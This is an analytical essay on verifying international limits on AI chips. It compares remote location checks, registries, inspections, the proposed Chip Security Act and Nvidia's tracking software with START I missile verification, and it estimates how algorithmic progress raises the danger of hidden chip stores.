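*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compares two ways of checking where chips are. In the first, inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Governments could start this immediately, but they would have to let foreign inspectors in. In the second, the chip itself, or a small processor added to it, reports the chip's location remotely. This needs no visits and could reveal only a general area, which may be more acceptable to an owner with secrets to protect.

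The remote method depends on the speed of signals. A server sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a digital signature made with its own secret key. In optical fiber, a signal travels about 200 km in a millisecond. The shortest distance from Singapore to the Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km, so a round trip between them would take at least 20 milliseconds. If a server in Singapore receives a correct reply after 2 milliseconds, the device that sent it is within 200 km. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because a congested network can delay a reply from a nearby chip.

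According to Scher and Thiergart, anyone who extracted a chip's key could fake its location. A smuggler could use the stolen key to answer location checks from a cheap computer in Singapore while the chip worked in China. Better protection against tampering would make this harder. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip controls that could withstand a capable government acting covertly, though less secure versions might be ready in months.

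Unused chips pose a more basic problem for the remote method, because a chip without power cannot reply. A chip that doesn't reply could still be in its box, it could be broken, or someone could have taken it to another country and disconnected it from the network.

| Unused chip | Rule in the draft | What inspectors could check | What a remote check could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a distributor's warehouse | Monitoring from production to installation | Number of boxes and serial numbers | Nothing while the chip is in its box |
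| Delivered but awaiting power | Declared facility and register | Number of chips and serial numbers | Nothing until the power is on |
| Switched off under the agreement | Continuous checks that it stays off | Cameras and power measurements | Silence, which does not establish location |
| Retired or broken | Counts until certified destruction | Stored chips and their destruction | A location only if it still works and has power |

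For most idle chips, a register backed by visits is the better tool. Inspectors could open a random sample of boxes rather than all of them. If 5 percent of the boxes in a large warehouse were empty or contained dummies, a sample of 60 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only 1 percent were, inspectors would need to open about 300 for the same chance. They could also test some of the sampled chips on a bench to check that each one returned the right key. This would combine the two methods without requiring thousands of stored chips to stay online.

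Physical registries are also proposed more often. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of measures for international AI agreements and found a registry of chip locations in seven. Four included verification by the chip itself, and only the 2025 draft required owners to consolidate chips in monitored facilities.

A registry lists only the chips that owners declare. As dangerous training comes to require fewer chips, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to fail before the other parts of an agreement do. Satellites can reliably find data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. Unplugged chips in a warehouse need neither the power nor the cooling, so finding them would depend on sales records, informants and the tracking of new chips from the factory. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer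 following chips to searching for secret data centers.

### The Chip Security Act

No government has adopted the 2025 draft, but the United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China and has trouble enforcing the restrictions. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

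The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to check the location of exported AI chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods in the bill: inspections, statements by companies, and location signals from the chips. In mid-November, senators were considering adding it and two other chip security bills to the annual defense bill. At the end of that month, The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026) still described tracking rules as pending legislation.

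Whether the law worked for unused chips would depend on how their location was checked. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose the method, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026). An inspection could find that boxed chips had disappeared from a warehouse in Malaysia, but a location signal could not. The reliability of a company's statement would depend on the company.

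Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be random or at short notice. This is a serious weakness because stored chips are easy to move. If a distributor knows that auditors come every June, it can borrow chips for the day or bring back the ones it has lent out. Under START I, once inspectors named the site they had chosen, the host had only nine hours to get them there. The Commerce Department could require surprise visits in its regulations, since "periodic" does not rule them out.

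Rehman also criticizes the deadlines. The department would have up to a year after enactment to require security mechanisms on exported chips, so a law passed in December 2026 might have no effect on shipments until December 2027. The requirement would cover chips that a company exports or transfers within a foreign country. It would not create a register of chips in American warehouses, which an agreement between the United States and China would need.

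### Nvidia's own checks

Nvidia has begun checking where its chips are without waiting for Congress. On November 30, 2026, it said that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips (neoclouds) would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software already covers more than 100,000 data center chips. It uses information from the servers and the delay in their communications to check whether the chips are where they should be (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026).

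That is a substantial trial of the technique, but 100,000 chips are only about half a percent of Epoch AI's worldwide total. The software monitors chips in working servers, so it can show that a chip has stopped reporting but not where it has gone. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), says that Nvidia will continue to visit customers after delivery to check that the chips are still at the approved site. It adds that the company has not said when the software requirement will start or whether it applies to equipment already in use.

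### Objections from chip makers and China

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him they could implement the measures but never put this in writing, according to Newsroom America's report on an interview in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

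The company's later use of Fleet Intelligence supports Foster's account, at least for running chips whose owners cooperate. The association's doubts are more reasonable if the law is meant to work against a government that can extract keys from chips. Those doubts have little bearing on the inspection option, which requires no new technology.

Nvidia's public objections have focused on remote control. In August 2025 it argued that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). A location check does not need to be able to disable a chip, so this argument does not apply to it directly. But an attacker could still target the check's secret key and the software that uses it, and a customer may find it hard to confirm that the software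 does nothing else.

Chinese officials have raised that suspicion. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. From Beijing's point of view, the proposed American law would let a rival government require location reports from equipment at Chinese companies or their overseas suppliers, and China would get no equivalent information in return.

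The 2025 draft would be more balanced, since American and Chinese inspectors would check both countries' chips. But it would also require each country to put its chips in a limited number of known places. Scher and colleagues consider this an advantage because chips in such places are easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement. A government that regards AI chips as a military asset could object to registering every large stock for the same reason Soviet planners resisted close tracking of their mobile missiles.

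## Testing the missile rules against AI chips

START I's rules covered a few hundred large, government-owned weapons, whereas AI chips number in the millions, travel in ordinary trucks and mostly belong to companies. Most of the START I measures could still work for chips in some form, but the distance rule would help very little.

| START I measure | Value for chips | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
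| Unit of account | Good | Inspectors can add up different chips by speed |
| Ceiling | Poor | It would have to fall every year as algorithms improved |
| Permitted places | Good for large stocks | One find at an unlisted site proves a violation, but satellites cannot see boxed chips |
| Separation | Poor | A drive takes hours and a training run takes days |
| Factory count | Very good | Few companies make the essential parts |
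| Site cap | Good, at a higher number | Inspectors could cover hundreds of sites but not tens of thousands |
| Inspection | Good at declared sites | Small hidden sites look like ordinary buildings |
| Certified destruction | Good | A crushed chip cannot return to use |

### Counting and capping chips

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues defines an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Inspectors can therefore add up chips of different makes, which is simpler than START I's separate rules for missiles in stages and in canisters. Boxed chips also appear to count under Article II, which treats chips in the same place as a cluster even if no cables connect them.

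A chip is a less stable unit to count than a missile. The two governments had agreed how many warheads each type of missile carried, and START I forbade them to increase that number. A chip's speed is also fixed, but better algorithms let the same chip train a more capable model.

A fixed ceiling on spare AI chips would weaken as training became more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a government with 36,000 chips in reserve would have to cut to 6,000 after one year and 1,000 after two to keep the reserve's training potential constant. START I could leave its ceiling on nondeployed mobile ICBMs at 250 for 15 years because a spare SS-24 carried ten warheads throughout.

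### Factories and older chips

Counting new items at the factory transfers best to AI chips. START I allowed permanent monitoring at three sites, and chip production is similarly concentrated. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants run the process behind most AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines these plants need. Koopmanschap and Barten add that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips, and that a secret plant for frontier chips is not feasible today because it would be too large and complex. China is developing its own supply chain, so monitors would need access there too.

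Monitors at Votkinsk could ignore anything too small to hold a missile. A chip fits in a pocket, so monitors would have to go inside a chip plant to count chips and record serial numbers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a closer model for this than START I. Scher and colleagues note that the agency uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities.

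Counting chips at the factory cannot correct a wrong count of the chips that already exist. START I had the same problem with the SS-24. About 20.2 million frontier AI chips already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further research to trace many of those without a named owner, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. A register that listed 99.9 percent of all the chips would still miss about 20,000. At the same error rate, a register of the Soviet Union's 377 deployed missiles of mobile types and a full reserve of 250 would miss less than one missile.

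### Declared sites and destruction

If AI chips were allowed only at listed sites, police who found 100 H100s in an undeclared warehouse would have proof of a violation, however many chips the owner had in total. START I could rely on satellites to photograph a large missile canister in the open, but evidence about chips would more often come from a customs officer, an employee or a sales record.

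Rules for AI chips would have to cover far more sites than START I's 50. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts (MW), and 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 MW, enough for about 100 H100s. Many of these hold no AI chips. Under START I, 15 visits a year could have covered 30 percent of 50 sites. The same coverage would take 300 visits a year for 1,000 sites and 9,000 for 30,000. A permanent agency could probably manage 300, since the IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, but 9,000 would require a far larger inspectorate.

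Unlike START I, the draft provides for challenge inspections, which can include suspected undeclared sites. Article III requires the Executive Council to approve these inspections by consensus. Under that wording, the United States or China could block a visit to its own territory, leaving the other in much the same position as under START I.

Destroying a chip should be easier to verify than destroying a missile, because a chip contains no explosive fuel and a shredder works quickly, but the number of chips makes the task difficult. Destruction also prevents better algorithms from making existing chips more useful, a problem that missiles did not pose. Scher and colleagues say that if governments decommissioned all AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to allow supervised chips so that people could keep using current AI models,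 and they accept that this makes a breakout faster.

### A hidden store of 1,000 chips

None of these rules directly slows an owner whose chips the inspectors do not know about. How dangerous such a store is depends on its size and on the training it could do. At the draft's assumed speed (8-bit numbers at half of peak), 16 H100s need 7.3 days for 10^22 operations, the level above which training requires approval, and about 731 days for the banned 10^24. With 1,000 chips, the time for 10^24 is:

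731 × 16 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 12 days

Scher and colleagues describe these settings as realistic but optimistic. At a quarter of peak speed, the run would take 23 days.

The owner might not need to train a new model. The draft caps further training of existing models at 10^23 operations, which 1,000 chips could reach in 28 hours. As of mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and anyone can download many of them.

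The result also depends on where governments set the training limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list other proposals that ban training above 10^25 or 10^27 operations. The same 1,000 chips would take about four months to reach 10^25 operations and about 32 years to reach 10^27. A higher limit makes a hidden store of chips less useful for breaking the agreement, but only because it allows more training in the open.

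The H100s in the store would cost about $31 million at the draft's 2025 price, which is within the cost range of a single Peacekeeper missile, before adjusting for inflation.

A stock of 1,000 chips would also be only about one in 20,000 of the world's chips. Fetter and Garwin thought a hidden stock of missiles mattered militarily only if it was a sizable fraction of the permitted stock. Scher and colleagues reject that standard for chips. They want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence even once, so they care about the absolute number of unmonitored chips. A government worried mainly about falling behind a rival would still care about the share, and would find 1,000 chips much less alarming.

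### Why 100 km would make little difference

At the convoy speeds assumed earlier, a spare missile 100 km from its launcher was 2.5 to 5 hours away. The crew could fire it within minutes of loading it, so the drive was a large part of the delay. If 1,000 chips have to train for 12 days after they arrive, the same drive adds only 1 to 2 percent to that time. Even a 1,000 km drive would add only one or two days, and trucks carrying chips could travel faster than a missile convoy.

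Installation would probably take longer than the drive. A thousand H100s fill 125 eight-chip servers. Workers have to mount the servers in racks, connect them to power, cooling and each other, and replace faulty parts. If the building is ready and a crew can install and test ten servers a day (a hypothetical rate), one crew needs about 13 days and four crews need three or four. If the building lacks enough power or cooling, the work could take months, however close the chips are stored.

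A rule meant to delay the use of stored chips should therefore limit the number of empty halls ready to receive them, rather than set a minimum distance. START I's ceiling of 110 nondeployed launchers is the better precedent, because it limited a breakout with declared equipment much more than the ceiling on missiles did.

How well this would work depends on the size of the store. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's power and cooling figures with the draft's training speed.

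| H100s | Power | Typical cooling | Time for 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Units like those on many commercial buildings | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, also found at hospitals and hotels | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | 28 hours |

A limit on empty data center halls could delay the use of 10,000 chips, because few buildings have 10 MW of power and cooling, and satellites can usually find those that do. It would be less likely to delay the use of 1,000 chips, which need cooling equipment no more unusual than a hospital's. A hundred chips and their cooling fit in a 12-meter container.

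Server halls are also less specialized than missile launchers. START I assumed that an SS-24 train could not launch an SS-25, but an owner can remove ordinary servers or older AI chips from a hall and install new ones. The hall's space and cooling might not suit the new chips perfectly, but the owner could spread the chips out. Inspectors would therefore have to treat thousands of occupied halls as places where new chips could be installed.

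### Warning time

Separation under START I also gave the other side a chance to see missiles move. For declared chips, seals and cameras would do this better than distance. Suppose inspectors check the seals on 1,000 boxed chips once a week, and the owner opens the boxes just after a visit. Installation takes four days and training takes 12, so when the inspectors return after seven days, other governments have nine days to respond before training ends. With monthly visits, training would end before the inspectors returned. For 10,000 chips in a ready hall, weekly visits would also be too infrequent, and inspectors would need cameras or seals that reported continuously.

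The draft gathers chips in monitored facilities instead of keeping them apart from the halls that could run them. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this lets the operator cut power to every chip in a facility from one point. That would help against a company that broke the rules. But if the host government broke them, it would control the switch, and other governments would have to rely on sanctions or more forceful measures.

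### Training at several sites

In distributed training, computers at different sites share one training run and exchange their results over a network. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that developers could use this method to exceed the draft's training limit with clusters too small for its registration rule, and recommends chip registries, whistleblower programs and challenge inspections. If chips can train where they are stored, the owner does not have to move them to a large hall, so a minimum distance rule would not delay training.

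Distributed training is less efficient than training in one place, so it needs more chips in total. Rahman notes that this makes a registry covering most of the world's chips harder to evade. The sites, however, could become harder to detect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the physical signs of frontier training could disappear within a decade if distributed training continues to scale, though it also quotes a view that whether distributed training can keep up with the frontier is unclear.

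Scher and Thiergart propose a countermeasure that separates chips electronically. Inspectors could allow groups of 128 chips to have fast connections within the group but only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection could carry answers to users but would be too slow for the group to join a larger training run efficiently. This would limit use more effectively than physical distance, but only for declared chips. Inspectors might also have to lower the permitted speed if distributed training methods improve.

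### Better algorithms and a fixed stock

Unlike a hidden missile, a hidden chip in effect becomes more powerful in storage, because algorithms improve. To measure that improvement, Ho and colleagues combined the scores of 179 AI models on 38 tests into one scale of capability. They then compared models of different sizes within three Llama families. Models in the same family shared training methods, so the comparison showed how much capability came from extra computation alone. They attributed the remaining progress at the frontier to better algorithms. Their central estimate is that the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, but results from the three families ranged from no fall to a fiftyfold one.

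Other estimates differ widely too. Scher and colleagues use an older figure of threefold a year. Their organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which found a rate of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for matching capabilities another model had already reached. A reader objected in a comment that a few unusually inefficient models drove the result. The next model to match a wasteful one will look like a large advance.

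The table shows how these rates would affect the store of 1,000 chips. Rahman assumes the 1.5-fold rate for a world in which an agreement restricts AI research.

| Yearly gain | Time to match today's 12-day run after one year | After two years | Years until 16 chips could match it in 12 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 8 days | 5 days | 10.2 |
| 3-fold | 4 days | 31 hours | 3.8 |
| 6-fold | 2 days | 8 hours | 2.3 |
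| 16-fold | 18 hours | 1 hour | 1.5 |
| 60-fold | 5 hours | 5 minutes | 1.0 |

If each chip's training potential grew sixfold a year, the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored could match the original potential of the 1,000-chip store in less than two and a half years. Lowering the threshold from 16 chips to 8 would offset less than five months of that progress. Even if half the hidden chips failed each year, the rest would have three times the training potential of the original stock after one year.

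The times in the table are probably too short, because some algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency by 10 percent at 10^20 operations and fourfold at 10^25. New algorithms could therefore help a small hidden cluster much less than they help frontier training runs. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but lacked the data to test it.

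Recent evidence from Anthropic still suggests that algorithms matter a great deal. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, said much of the recent gain in capabilities had come from better algorithms and not only from more computation. He also said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that progress could accelerate as AI does more of the research. Anthropic now recommends that regulators lower their threshold for large developers' models from 10^26 to 10^25 operations.

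On the draft's assumptions, 10,000 hidden H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about four months. A facility with that many chips is near the smallest that satellites can reliably find. Matching a frontier model would also require the developer's methods and data, so keeping those secret would give some protection that a chip register could not.

The draft makes its limits adjustable so that they can keep up. The head of the Technical Body would have the power, which START I did not need, to lower the training limits or the cluster threshold immediately for 30 days. After that, the Executive Council would have to approve the change.

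### Private owners

Private ownership makes chips harder to track, though START I's monitoring rights did cover a private company's plant, Thiokol's in Utah. Scher and colleagues also cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States applied to private firms through a 1998 law. Their draft would leave chips in private ownership, and they suggest the US government could pay compensation if it had to seize any.

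Commercial use helps inspectors because a company loses money on idle chips, so it has a reason to declare them and put them to work, while a government might gladly pay to keep a reserve. But commercial use also makes chips easier to hide. A truckload of chips could be one of thousands of normal deliveries, whereas a mobile ICBM on an ordinary highway was suspicious by itself.

### How long verification could keep up

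Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement even if they had to do it very soon. Most of the methods they review still need years of development, but they expect physical inspections to substitute for many of the missing technologies. Koopmanschap and Barten are also fairly optimistic about controlling declared chips and new production. If governments track every new chip, they only need to search for chips made earlier.

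The sceptics' best argument is that the search for untracked chips gets harder if a dangerous training run needs only 1,000 chips, or even 100, instead of 10,000. Better factory monitoring would not help find chips that left the factory before monitoring began. Starting monitoring early would therefore leave fewer untracked chips and give inspectors more time before small stocks became dangerous.

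The time available would depend largely on whether governments could slow research into algorithms. If algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year, 16 chips would need about ten years to match what 1,000 can do today, compared with 2.3 years at a sixfold annual rate. The draft therefore restricts research as well as hardware. Satellites and seals cannot detect research, so Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They consider this workable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.
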